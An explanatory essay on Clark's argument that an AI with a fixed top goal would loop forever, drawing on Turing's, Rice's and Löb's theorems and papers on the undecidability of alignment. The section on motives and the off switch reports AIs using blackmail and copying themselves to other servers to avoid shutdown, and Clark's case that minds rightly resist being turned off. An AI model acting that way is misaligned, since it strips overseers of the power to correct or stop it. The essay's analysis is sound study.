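# John K. Clark's argument that an AI with a fixed goal cannot be stable

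## Friendly AI and the halting problem

John K. Clark, a long-standing contributor to the Extropians, SL4 and Everything mailing lists, argued in list posts that a mind with an unchangeable top goal (the goal an agent pursues for its own sake) would sooner or later fall into an infinite loop. He based this on Alan Turing's 1936 theorem about the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a computer program will ever stop. He was arguing against "Friendly AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal for an AI designed so that its goals are, and remain, good for humanity. If Clark is right, nobody can build a Friendly AI with a fixed goal.

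### The mailing lists

The Extropians list took its name from extropianism, a philosophy that expects science and technology to let people live indefinitely. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) said the list's favourite topics were spectacular technology, feats of rational argument, futuristic science and psychology, anarcho-capitalist ethics, and policy in the remote future. He also relayed a complaint that members spent too little time on what to do now.

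SL4, short for "shock level 4", was a narrower list. It existed by October 2000, when Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* that he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel were trading comments on Friendly AI there. In February 2002, Yudkowsky warned newcomers in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that the list was meant more for advanced topics than for "rehashing the basics".

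Wei Dai opened the Everything list in January 1998 to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, Dai (1998) suggested reading papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) reported that many people at the Singularity Institute, which had published Yudkowsky's proposal, had been following the list for years.

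Clark's argument therefore reached readers who already cared about both computation and the goals of future minds. In October 2009 an opponent on SL4, Powell (2009), wrote in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here* that he had tried to set Clark right several times before and that it had never helped. It is hard to establish when the dispute began because the surviving record has a gap. A commenter on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* noted that the archive of the list's successor, extropy-chat, begins about a year and a half after the older archive stops.

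### The goal system in *Creating Friendly AI*

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendliness by its results. An AI that can make real-world plans should benefit humans and not harm them, however far it later improves itself. The definition does not require any particular mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

He ruled out designs that rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since either approach would work for a while and then fail utterly. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody can hold an advanced AI by force, so the remaining option is an AI that behaves well because it wants to.

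In this design, a mind has a picture of how the world is and a picture of how it should be, and it chooses the actions it predicts will lead from the first to the second. Its actions depend on its beliefs as much as on its goal, so a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. Most of the goals it pursues at any moment are subgoals, which it adopts only because they serve a further goal. A person opens the car door to get into the car, and gets into the car to drive to work. The chain ends at the top goal, which Yudkowsky called the supergoal.

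In Yudkowsky's example of how value passes down the chain from goals to subgoals, a mind assigns action A a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A a desirability of 8.94. It chooses A, whose value is the difference, 14.81. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E becomes a subgoal with a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of the goals that A serves then becomes less desirable, so that A's desirability drops to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and E's value falls to 8.35, although nothing about E itself has changed. A subgoal that no longer helps achieve any goal loses its value, and the mind drops it.

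Subgoals are a convenience, since a mind with enough computing power could instead score each possible action directly by how much it is expected to advance the top goal. Deep Blue, for example, counted pieces to judge a chess position, although pieces matter only as a means to winning. Yudkowsky stressed that subgoals change when the world changes, or when the mind's picture of it does, "even if the supergoals are absolutely constant". He added that supergoals do not automatically have this flexibility, and that a designer who wanted them to have it might need to build it in deliberately.

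On its own, that passage could describe the kind of fixed-goal mind Clark attacked, one whose top goal cannot be changed by anything it learns or decides. But the rest of the design makes "fixed" a doubtful description. Yudkowsky distinguished between getting a particular decision right, which he called Friendship content, and building an AI that can and wants to learn what Friendliness is. He relied almost entirely on the learning. Programmers will almost certainly make mistakes, he reasoned, so the architecture has to be able to recover from them, and in an AI that wants to learn, errors of content are still risks but small ones. He thought that, in theory, the programmers might not need a formal account of Friendliness and could simply answer the AI's questions about hypothetical and real decisions and let it generalise.

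In Yudkowsky's ideal, a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher wrote a better treatise with an utterly different underlying philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match. Yudkowsky cautioned that this described perfection without considering the drawbacks, and that so much openness to philosophy might make the AI's morality more fragile. But he thought a real Friendly AI should also be sensitive to its programmers' intentions, including those about its independence from them.

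In this design, the AI's wish to be Friendly stays constant, but its understanding of Friendliness can be revised. A critic can fairly object that the wish to get Friendliness right is itself a fixed top goal, since the designers mean it to last. That seems correct, so Clark's argument can still be made against this goal. But the goal is much less rigid than a list of commands, and Yudkowsky said explicitly that the field was not about drawing up such lists.

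### What Turing proved

In 1935 Turing learned of a question from the mathematician David Hilbert: is there a definite method for deciding, for any given mathematical proposition, whether it is provable? To show that there is none, Turing first had to define a method exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* recounts that he did so by imagining a machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape according to a finite table of rules, which would now be called a program. The tape can always be extended, but real computers have finite memory, and Powell's objection to Clark depends partly on that limit.

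Turing's original proof concerned machines that print digits forever, and later writers recast it in terms of halting. The halting problem is to decide, given the text of a program P and an input x, whether P eventually halts when run on x. No single program always finishes and gives the correct answer for every P and x.

The proof is short. Suppose that somebody has written one, and call it H. Use H as a component of a new program, D, which works like this:

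1. D takes the text of some program P as its input.
2. It runs H to find out whether P halts when given P's own text as input.
3. If H outputs "halts", D goes into a loop and never stops. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops at once.

When D is given its own text as input, it runs for ever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. This proof works by giving a machine its own description as input, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing preferred a version that did this.

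The proof shows that every candidate H fails on some program. It does not show that there is a single program on which every candidate fails, and no such program exists. Any given program with a given input either halts or runs for ever, so one of two trivial procedures, one that always outputs "halts" and one that always outputs "runs for ever", is correct about it. People may not know which of the two is correct in a particular case, but Turing's theorem shows only that no one method is correct in every case.

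It is easy to tell whether many particular programs halt. One that prints a word and ends will halt, and one that only repeats the same instruction forever will not. Whole families of programs are just as easy. For example, a programmer can write a test for whether a number is prime and prove that it finishes on every input.

Running a program for long enough will reveal that it halts, if it does, but showing that it never halts requires a proof. Suppose a formal system with machine-checkable rules and no false theorems could prove non-halting for every program that runs forever. One could then decide whether any program halts by alternating between running it and searching for a proof that it never halts, since one of the two would eventually succeed. Turing's theorem rules this out, so any formal system with checkable rules and no false theorems must leave some never-ending programs without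 a proof that they never end. This result is the strongest support for Clark's argument, because it means that a task can be hopeless even though a given method of reasoning never shows that it is.

### A program that searches for a counterexample

Goldbach's conjecture provides an example. In a 1742 letter to Leonhard Euler, Christian Goldbach proposed that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test this by starting at 4 and trying every way of splitting the number into two primes. If it finds one (4 = 2 + 2), it moves on to the next even number (6 = 3 + 3, then 8 = 3 + 5). If it reaches an even number that it cannot split, it prints that number and stops. Each check is finite and routine, but the program halts if and only if the conjecture is false, so determining whether it halts would settle the conjecture.

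An infinite loop, in the strict sense, is a computation that returns to an earlier state and so repeats itself. If the program does run forever, it is not in such a loop, because the number it tests keeps growing. People also use the term loosely for any work that never ends, and the two senses are easy to confuse in this debate.

Goldbach's conjecture was still open in early December 2026, even though AI systems, and people working with them, had solved dozens of open problems in the preceding months (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, still called it a conjecture on 4 December. One of the solved problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which Yudkowsky had used in 2001 as his example of a problem somebody might set an AI. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's internal Claude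 models, proved it in November 2026.

Some close relatives of the Goldbach program are known to halt or to run forever. Goldbach also guessed that every odd number above 1 is a prime plus twice a square, allowing zero as a square. A program that searches for an exception to that guess halts at 5777. Another program is the original with "prime" replaced by "number that has an odd count of prime factors", counting repeats. This includes every prime, but also numbers such as 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3), so a successful split is easier to find. In 2024 the mathematician Alexander Mangerel proved that such a split exists for all sufficiently large even numbers, provided that a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved it for every even number above 2 without that assumption, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a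 report on a Chinese news portal. There is now a computer-checked proof that this program never halts, but nobody knows whether the original, which differs in only one condition, ever does.

Goldbach's conjecture had already come up in this circle as a task for an AI. In his October 2000 post, Yudkowsky paraphrased a worry of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that an AI told to solve the conjecture might wipe out humanity to stop people from interfering. Yudkowsky thought this was an elementary confusion, in which a subgoal overrides the supergoal it is supposed to serve. Minsky's AI would be dangerous because nothing could turn it from its task. Clark instead concluded that a mind unable to give up a goal would end up achieving nothing.

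That conclusion would also contradict the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, leaving aside goals that are unmanageably complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

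## Clark's case against an unchangeable goal

Clark wrote on 22 November 2025 that Turing had proved a mind with a fixed top goal "couldn't work". He said such a mind would be "a sucker for getting drawn into an infinite loop", and the computer running it would produce nothing but heat. Evolved minds avoid this, he argued, because they get bored. He concluded that any intelligent entity must be able, under some circumstances, to scrap its entire goal structure.

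### The posts, 1996 to 2025

Clark and Yudkowsky were arguing on the Extropians list more than four years before *Creating Friendly AI*. On 6 December 1996, Clark (1996) replied to Yudkowsky's remark that philosophers were still debating what causality is. Clark said that by "A caused B" he meant only that B always occurs at some point after A, and he added that modern physics allows some events to have no cause. This exchange was about causality, not goals, but Clark used the same distinction between cause and chance almost 29 years later to argue that AIs have motives.

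This report relies on the account of an opponent, Powell, for the SL4 dispute of October 2009. Powell quoted one sentence of Clark's, about computers with finite memory, and otherwise paraphrased him, hedging with "seems". By this account, Clark worried about a "fixed goal mind" that keeps trying the same thing in a pointless loop, and thought a mind with changeable goals would be immune to the halting problem. Powell also discussed getting bored and giving up, apparently as Clark's remedy. All of this matches what Clark wrote in 2025, so the paraphrase is probably fair.

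In November 2025 Clark spent a week on the Everything list arguing with another member, Brent Meeker, about whether an AI has motives at all (*When will the singularity happen?*, Clark 2025). He wrote there on 12 November that evolution gave people rules of behaviour that are only suggestions, since every one of them has exceptions, but he did not mention Turing. Ten days later he reused that passage almost word for word on two other lists, ExI chat and his own list, Extropolis. He added that even the rule about self-preservation has exceptions, and then made the argument from Turing.

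Clark was replying to an essay by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argued that a system can be highly intelligent without having goals of its own, and can apply its intelligence to whatever task people give it. The list member Keith Henson had given the AI in his story *The Clinic Seed* a few human motivations, mainly a wish for the good opinion of people and other AIs, and he asked how that could go wrong when he forwarded the essay. Clark addressed Drexler, but his answer also applies to Henson's AI, because Clark thought no such wish could be permanent.

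Clark made his argument from Turing in response to a sentence about Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Drexler pointed out that the thesis applies only to systems that pursue final goals, and Clark replied that no working mind has a permanent goal. Both men doubted that advanced AIs must have fixed final goals, but Drexler thought an AI might have no goals of its own, while Clark thought it must have goals and that all of them are temporary.

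So in late 2025 Clark still held the argument, and he had not softened it. He presented it as something Turing had proved.

### The steps of the argument

Clark's own version takes up only a few sentences. Laid out in order, with the conclusion about Friendly AI added, it runs as follows:

1. A mind with an unchangeable top goal never gives that goal up, whatever it learns.
2. No single method can tell, for every task, whether work on the task will ever end.
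3. Such a mind will therefore meet a task that never ends, will be unable to find this out, and will work on it for ever.
4. Minds that function well escape because they get bored. They stop without any proof that the task is hopeless, and they can drop any goal in this way.
5. A mind that functions well therefore has no unchangeable goal.
6. A Friendly AI would need one, since its goal has to remain good for humanity. Nobody can build a Friendly AI that works.

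The November 2025 post does not mention Friendly AI, so the last step applies the post's conclusion to the proposal Clark had opposed earlier. Only the second step comes from Turing's theorem, which Turing proved in 1936, though Clark gave the date as 1935. The rest is Clark's own reasoning about minds, which the theorem does not prove.

The inference from the second step to the third is the most open to objection. If no method can recognise every hopeless task, a mind might meet one it fails to recognise, but it won't necessarily do so. Clark's wording covers both possibilities, since "a sucker for" describes a weakness and "couldn't work" describes certain failure. To rule out Friendly AI, he needs to show that failure is certain or nearly certain.

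A defender of Clark's argument could argue that a Friendly AI is supposed to last so long that it will eventually fall into a trap. Suppose that each new task has one chance in a thousand of being a trap, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding every trap is then 0.999ⁿ after n tasks, which is about 37% after 1,000 tasks and below 1% after 5,000. Over an unlimited future it falls to zero. This assumes that the risk per task stays the same. If the AI learns to avoid traps better and the risk shrinks fast enough, the chance of never falling into one can stay well above zero forever.

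The kind of goal also matters. Suppose a mind's unchangeable top goal is to find a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is false, a patient search will succeed. If it is true and the mind can prove it, the mind will learn that its goal is impossible and have nothing useful left to do, but this results from having an impossible goal it cannot change, not from Turing's theorem. Clark's argument needs the remaining case, in which the conjecture is true but the mind's methods can never prove it, so the mind searches forever without learning that the search is hopeless.

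Being good for humanity is not a search of this sort, and Clark did not say in 2025 which task would trap an AI with that goal. The best candidate may be working out what Friendliness requires. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to keep learning the answer, and nothing guarantees that it would ever finish. If it refused to act until then, it might never act. It could avoid this trap by acting on its best current answer, at some risk of being wrong.

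### Boredom and human goals

Clark described boredom as "a judgement call on when to call it quits", after which the mind sets itself a slightly more realistic goal. People get bored at different points. He guessed that the world's great mathematicians have a very high boredom point, which lets them concentrate ferociously until they solve a problem, and that this may also explain their reputation for being a bit odd.

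A judgement call can do what Turing's theorem rules out for any infallible test, because it is allowed to be wrong. A rule such as "stop after 2,000 failures" always ends the search, but sometimes too soon. For example, the first exception to Goldbach's guess about odd numbers is 5777. A program that starts from 3 reaches it on the 2,888th test, so the rule would stop the search 888 tests too early. A higher limit would have caught the exception, but no program can calculate a high enough limit for every search. If one could, people could solve the halting problem by running each program up to its limit and checking whether it had stopped. Clark was right to call boredom a judgement, and in his remark about mathematicians he recognises that a high boredom point has advantages as well as disadvantages.

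His evidence that minds can drop any goal comes from human beings. Evolution's rules "tend to push us in certain directions", he wrote, and people sometimes go against all of them, including the rule of self-preservation. He put the general claim in one line: "No goal or utility function is sacrosanct, not survival, not even happiness." (A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them.)

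Clark gave no examples, but people have died for their children or for a cause. Such cases show that survival is not an unchangeable top goal in humans. They give less support to the wider claim that people can drop every goal. A parent who dies to save a child gives up survival for something the parent values more, and that value may never have changed.

Brent Allsop, another member of Extropolis, replied the same day that some motivations are self-evidently logical, such as preferring existence to nonexistence. He expected sufficiently intelligent computers to arrive at such motivations by reasoning. If Allsop is right, they would all share at least one motive, though he did not claim it was impossible to override.

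Clark also argued that evolution never produced a mind with a fixed goal because such a mind could not work. Drexler's essay, which Clark was answering, contains a good reply, although Drexler directed it at a different argument. Drexler argued that evolution selects whole organisms for survival and reproduction, while AI developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures for how well they perform tasks. On this view, many familiar features of animal minds result from how evolution selected them and are not requirements of intelligence. An animal has to eat, escape predators and find a mate, and several competing drives may serve it better than a single goal even if a mind with a single goal is perfectly possible. The absence of fixed-goal minds in nature is therefore weak evidence that nobody could build one.

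In a newer argument from the 2025 posts, Clark compared the weights of a neural network, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to evolution's rules. He said that both push a system in certain directions but allow exceptions. If so, a neural network may have no single top goal stored anywhere for its makers to lock. That would be a serious problem for anyone trying to build a fixed-goal mind from a neural network, even if infinite loops were not a concern.

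### Motives and the off switch

In his exchange with Meeker, Clark gave another reason to doubt that an advanced AI would stay obedient. Meeker held that having information and drawing inferences from it is different from having motivations. Clark asked why, in that case, an AI had resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off. He added that AIs had copied themselves to other servers and tried to hide the evidence from people.

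Clark's general argument was that an AI does one thing rather than another either for a reason or for no reason, which would make its choice random. Since AIs plainly don't act randomly, he concluded that something must motivate them. Meeker answered that a person's query motivates them, so their motivation is merely derivative. Clark replied that he had prompted Meeker's latest email, so Meeker's motivation was derivative too.

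Clark's answer is partly fair, since a motive can come from outside and still be a motive. But by the same argument, a thermostat would have wants, because it turns the heating on for a reason and not at random. Few people would accept that. The premise that behaviour is either caused or random cannot justify Clark's step from "something caused this behaviour" to "the system wanted this".

Clark then turned from motives to self-preservation. He argued that an intelligent AI can foresee that it will achieve nothing while it is off, and that it has no assurance that anyone will turn it back on. Meeker asked why it should mind if it could expect to wake up later. Clark asked in return whether Meeker would mind being put in liquid nitrogen overnight and waking up in 2125. He concluded that intelligent minds of any kind do not want outsiders to have the power to turn them off or erase them. In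 his reply to Drexler, he added that, morally, "you really can't blame it".

Drexler had already allowed for behaviour like the blackmail. Language models learn from the writing of people who value their own survival, so a model may imitate that attitude when the context prompts it. He thought developers could modify such learned patterns more easily than a basic drive. The incidents therefore do not refute him, but they support Clark's more modest claim that an AI may act against its makers to avoid being shut down.

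None of this depends on the halting problem. It would threaten a safety plan that relied on an off switch far more than it would threaten Yudkowsky's plan, which does not depend on restraining the AI by force. The AI he wanted might resist being turned off by somebody who meant harm and still be Friendly.

### Getting stuck and goal drift

People who call a fixed-goal AI unstable because of Clark's argument may mean that it could get stuck, working forever on a hopeless task, or that its goal could drift, so that it ends up pursuing something else. An AI cannot do both at once with the same goal, because getting stuck in Clark's sense requires the goal not to change.

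Clark's appeal to Turing supports only the claim that an AI with a fixed goal would get stuck. The lack of a general test, the unending task and the space heater all belong to a scenario in which the AI is in trouble because its goal never changes. His claims about boredom, exceptions to self-preservation and neural network weights concern minds whose goals can change, so they support the claim that an AI's goal could drift. His argument about the off switch supports neither claim.

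Clark's case against Friendly AI is strongest when its two conclusions form a dilemma, although he did not present it that way in 2025. If the designers make the goal unchangeable, the AI will get stuck. If they let it grow bored with any goal, it may grow bored with being good to people. The second half of the dilemma does not rely on Turing's work, but it needs more than the mere possibility that the goal could change. Clark said that minds must be able to scrap their goals "under certain circumstances", and the circumstance he described was a goal that had turned out to be unrealistic. An AI making steady progress in helping people might never be in that position.

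Clark's reasoning about the off switch also counts against goal drift. An AI that wants something has a reason to stay on, because it can't get what it wants if it is turned off. For the same reason, it should protect its present goal, because it can expect that goal to go unserved if it later wants something else. Drexler listed this protection, which he called goal-content integrity, alongside self-preservation as useful for almost any final goal. Clark accepted the reasoning for survival but did not discuss it for goals. To keep both parts of his view, he would have to explain why boredom overrides an AI's interest in keeping its goal.

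Both halves of the dilemma also depend on the assumption that a mind can give up a hopeless task only if it is also free to give up its top goal. Clark did not defend this assumption in these posts.

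## Whether the halting problem supports the conclusion

Clark's appeal to Turing works only if the halting problem endangers a mind with a fixed goal more than it endangers other minds. In his SL4 post of 14 October 2009, Powell argued that it does not, because Turing's theorem requires unlimited memory, which no real computer has, and because the theorem concerns computation in general and has nothing to do with goals. The first reason is correct but has little practical force, while the second is enough to defeat the appeal to Turing.

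### Closed machines with finite memory

Powell relied on a computer science paper's theorem that someone observing a realistic computer can in principle detect that a computation on it will never halt. The proof works by counting states. A state is the full contents of the machine's memory and processor, which together determine what it does next. A machine with 8 bits of state has 2⁸ = 256 possible states, so unless it halts, it must repeat one within 257 steps. Since each state determines the next, the machine is then in an infinite loop in the strict sense, and an observer who has kept a list of its states knows that it will never halt.

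A repeated state proves that a machine is looping only if nothing from outside reaches the machine. A web server may return to the same waiting state thousands of times a day, but it isn't stuck, because the next request will change its state. Powell therefore excluded input and randomness. An AI that deals with people receives new input all the time, so a repeated state would not prove that it was looping.

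Extra storage causes a similar problem. In an online discussion, William Naylor defended a loop detector that needed three times the memory of the machine it monitored. Biggar (1996) replied that once he attached a tape drive to the machine, the detector would need three times the combined capacity of every tape that would ever exist.

Listing every state is infeasible at ordinary memory sizes, even for a closed machine. One mebibyte of memory is 8,388,608 bits, so it has 2^8,388,608 possible states, or roughly 10 to the power of 2.5 million. Even the paper Powell cited describes the result as only theoretical for this reason, and Clark had made the same point. Powell disagreed, arguing that a mind could split its code into small functions, each using a few mebibytes, and test them all. He expected terabytes of states at most and said "you can buy drives that big these days".

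That estimate apparently comes from an error in Powell's formula, which squares the number of bits instead of raising 2 to that number. For one mebibyte, his formula gives about 70 trillion states, and a drive of about 9 terabytes could store one bit for each. By the correct formula, the same drive could cover a machine with only 46 bits of memory, less than six bytes. His claim that exhaustive checking is tractable therefore fails.

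Some of what he wanted is still possible, because an observer does not have to list the states. It can run two copies of the program, one twice as fast as the other, and keep comparing them. If the program is looping, the copies will eventually be in the same state. For a loop of a thousand steps, this happens within a thousand steps after the slower copy enters the loop. A mind can therefore detect that it is repeating a short loop, but this method would not work on the Goldbach program in any reasonable time, because that program repeats no state until it runs out of memory.

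### Clark's answer about finite memory

Clark answered, as Powell quoted him, that if there are limits even with infinite memory, "you sure as hell are going to have limitations" on a real computer. But undecidability does not carry over from unlimited memory to finite memory, because reducing memory restricts the programs to be checked as well as the checker. No method can decide halting for every program whose memory can always grow, but an ordinary computer can decide it for every closed program that fits in 8 bits.

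Clark was more convincing about what "infinite" means here. He pointed out in *Searle* (Clark 1998) that a Turing machine needs only a tape of indeterminate length, since it can use only a finite amount of tape in a finite number of steps. The theorem requires that nobody can set a limit on the tape in advance, and Biggar's tape drive shows why such a limit can be hard to state even for a real machine.

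The same disagreement had come up on the Extropians list in December 2000, when Clark offered the Goldbach program as proof that "You can't predict what a finite state machine will do." Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Immortality*, answered that a Pentium II with 512 megabytes of memory cannot hold a number above 2^4,294,967,296, so a computer with 1,024 megabytes could determine whether the Pentium would halt. That would show only whether the conjecture fails for some number the Pentium can hold, which has at most about 1.3 billion digits. Fabulich added that checking the larger computer would take a still larger one. A mind that wants to check itself therefore faces a real difficulty, since it can't be larger than itself.

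There is also a limit on how quickly a checker can predict whether a program will halt. McCarthy (2006), one of the founders of AI research, described this limit on a mailing list as a finite version of Turing's theorem. Running a program for n steps shows whether it halts within n steps, and McCarthy argued that no checker can always find out in much less time. Suppose a checker could always answer correctly in under n/2 steps. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program, because the program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would halt within n steps, and would otherwise stop right after the checker answered, before reaching n steps.

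If Clark meant limits of this kind, he was right. A mind with finite memory can face a question that it could settle in principle, but not soon enough for the answer to be useful.

### Minds with changeable goals

None of these limits is specific to minds with fixed goals. A mind that can change every goal is also a program, so Turing's theorem applies to it too. Powell argued that changeable goals do not make a mind immune to the halting problem. He compared boredom to his earlier suggestion of a separate thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the main work. Both are ways of noticing a lack of progress and trying something else. He wrote that a mind that kept repeating itself regardless "isn't a 'fixed goal mind', it's a moron".

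Two AIs could both drop any subgoal after a million steps without progress, even if only one of them applies this rule to its top goal too. Both would quit a hopeless subgoal at the same step, and both would wrongly quit a subgoal that would have succeeded at step 1,000,001. Any rule that ends every hopeless search will sometimes make this mistake, and being free to drop the top goal doesn't change that.

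A mind with changeable goals can also get stuck. It may grow bored with one goal, turn to another, grow bored with that and go back to the first. Whatever its goals are, a deterministic mind with finite memory and no input must eventually either halt or repeat a state, and once it repeats a state it is in an infinite loop. Input or a source of random numbers can prevent this, but designers can supply these to a mind with a fixed goal too.

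Neither AI has to abandon a task for good. Each can work on several tasks in turn and give every task more time in each round. With enough time and memory, it will complete every task that can be completed, and a hopeless task will never block the others. Progress on every task is slower this way, so a mind with a deadline will still have to neglect some tasks.

Clark could reply that a fixed-goal mind can never get bored with its top goal. Clark (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, warned that an unalterable top goal might be "impossible or ridiculous", or might lead to an infinite loop. That is a good reason not to choose such a goal, but Turing's theorem does not show that every fixed goal has these problems.

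### Rice's theorem and machines that halt

Clark's 2024 post also used the Goldbach program for a different argument. He reasoned that if people can't predict whether such a simple machine will stop, they will never predict how a superintelligent computer will treat them. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026) argues more formally that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour, and that powerful AI models will therefore be unpredictable. Both arguments are about whether outsiders can tell what an AI will do, not whether the AI will get stuck.

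The relevant result is Rice's theorem, from 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem does not cover facts about a program's description, such as whether a machine has at most 100 states.

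For any program M and input x, the proof constructs an AI that runs M on x without showing the results, then prints a harmful instruction if M finishes. This AI does harm if and only if M halts on x. A method that could tell, for every AI, whether it would ever do harm could therefore decide whether any given program halts on a given input, which Turing proved impossible.

Rice's theorem, like Turing's, does not settle what people can prove about a particular program, even one that has gone unsolved for years. The relative of the Goldbach program that GPT-6 Astra settled in 2026 had been an open question on a mathematics forum since 2018, and the first version of the proof was two pages long, according to 凤凰网. Designers can also choose to build a program whose behaviour they can prove.

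*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. They assume somebody has written a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They use Rice's theorem to prove that no method can decide, for every AI, whether all its outputs will pass the judge. If an AI always halts, however, a tester can run it on every possible input and submit each output to the judge. This always gives an answer in principle, but an input of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values.

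An easier method is to run the judge whenever somebody uses the AI, and replace any output that fails with a stock reply that passes. The combined system always satisfies the judge, whatever the AI inside it computes. More generally, designers can build an unlimited number of AIs that provably have a desired property by starting with components that provably have it and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

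The paper proves less than the word "resolve" in its title suggests. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make an AI aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. Halting only makes it decidable whether the AI is aligned. The method also depends on a judge that captures what people value, and nobody has written one.

The guarantee that a system will halt is also easy to lose. A language model halts after each reply if its developers cap the length, but an agent that keeps calling the model may run forever. Powell's plan to test functions one at a time has the same problem, since a program may never halt even if each of its parts does. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system to stop, and a utility function U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with running time t.

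This utility function never changes, yet an agent that maximises it can have good reason to give up. Designers can therefore build something like boredom into a fixed goal. Melo and colleagues set two general conditions on the cost, that it keep rising and that it eventually exceed every reward, but these do not guarantee halting. Suppose the only reward is 100 and each hour adds 1 to the cost, which meets both conditions. After 500 hours, an agent that sees a 2% chance of success in the next hour still has reason to continue, because that hour offers an expected reward of 2 for a cost of 1, and stopping would not recover the 500 already incurred. If the agent never revises its estimate, it may never stop. Melo and colleagues' exponential cost avoids this problem, because each further hour eventually costs more than the reward.

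Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AIs to finite machines that halt is not enough. A tester can in principle check any one finite machine, though this may take impossibly long. But no method can verify every safety property across all possible finite machines, and an AI that rewrites itself may turn into one that nobody has checked. Gumbau Mezquita also considers self-modification procedures that turn some safe programs into unsafe ones. Under certain technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next modification will change its safety status.

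This result is awkward for Clark, because a mind that can scrap its entire goal structure is especially hard to certify as safe. But Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in concluding that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. An AI inside the filter that Melo and colleagues describe could keep rewriting itself, and its outputs would still pass the judge, as long as it always halted and could not alter the filter.

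### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An AI that tries to prove its successor trustworthy faces another obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They considered agents that act only when they can prove that the action meets a given condition. The action might be building another agent, presumably a better one.

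Before it builds the successor, the first agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the agent must prove that its own system proves only truths. Löb's theorem prevents this. According to the theorem, if a formal system that includes basic arithmetic proves "if S is provable here, then S is true", it also proves S. Let S be the statement 0 = 1. A system that proved that all its own theorems are true would prove that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

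The agent could approve a successor with a weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that a machine has the same problem when it considers rewriting its own code, because it cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

Researchers have found ways around the obstacle. Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three common assumptions that lead to Löb's theorem once an agent can reason about self-referential sentences: the agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, it knows what it knows, and it knows everything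 its logic proves. The paper presents two logics that avoid the obstacle while keeping a plausible account of knowledge and belief.

The obstacle may also matter little for AIs that do not rely on proof. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) observed that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning, not logic. He argued that an agent that proves something about the outside world must still start from assumed probabilities, so its proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

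For a fixed-goal mind, the risk from Löb's theorem is goal drift. If an AI cannot prove that its successor will keep its goal, it may build the successor anyway, and the goal may change. If it insists on proof, it can keep its present code and continue its work. A mind with changeable goals would face the same obstacle if it wanted to prove that its successor's reasoning was sound.

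## Whether a fixed goal forces an agent to persist

An agent with a fixed top goal can, for most goals, still abandon a hopeless task. The goal fixes how the agent scores outcomes, and the agent can keep the same scores while it changes its mind about which task is worth its time. Clark wrongly assumed that a mind can abandon a hopeless task only if it can also abandon its top goal. He is right about agents that value a single impossible result and nothing else, because they will never stop trying to get it.

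### The exchange of February 2002

Clark and Yudkowsky argued about AI goals in a February 2002 thread on the Extropians list, "AI:This is how we do it". Clark wrote that any AI able to improve itself can also destroy itself. He concluded that its builders would have to hardwire it "at the very lowest level" to feel that some outcomes are good and others bad. He said it would find matters of survival "not boring at all".

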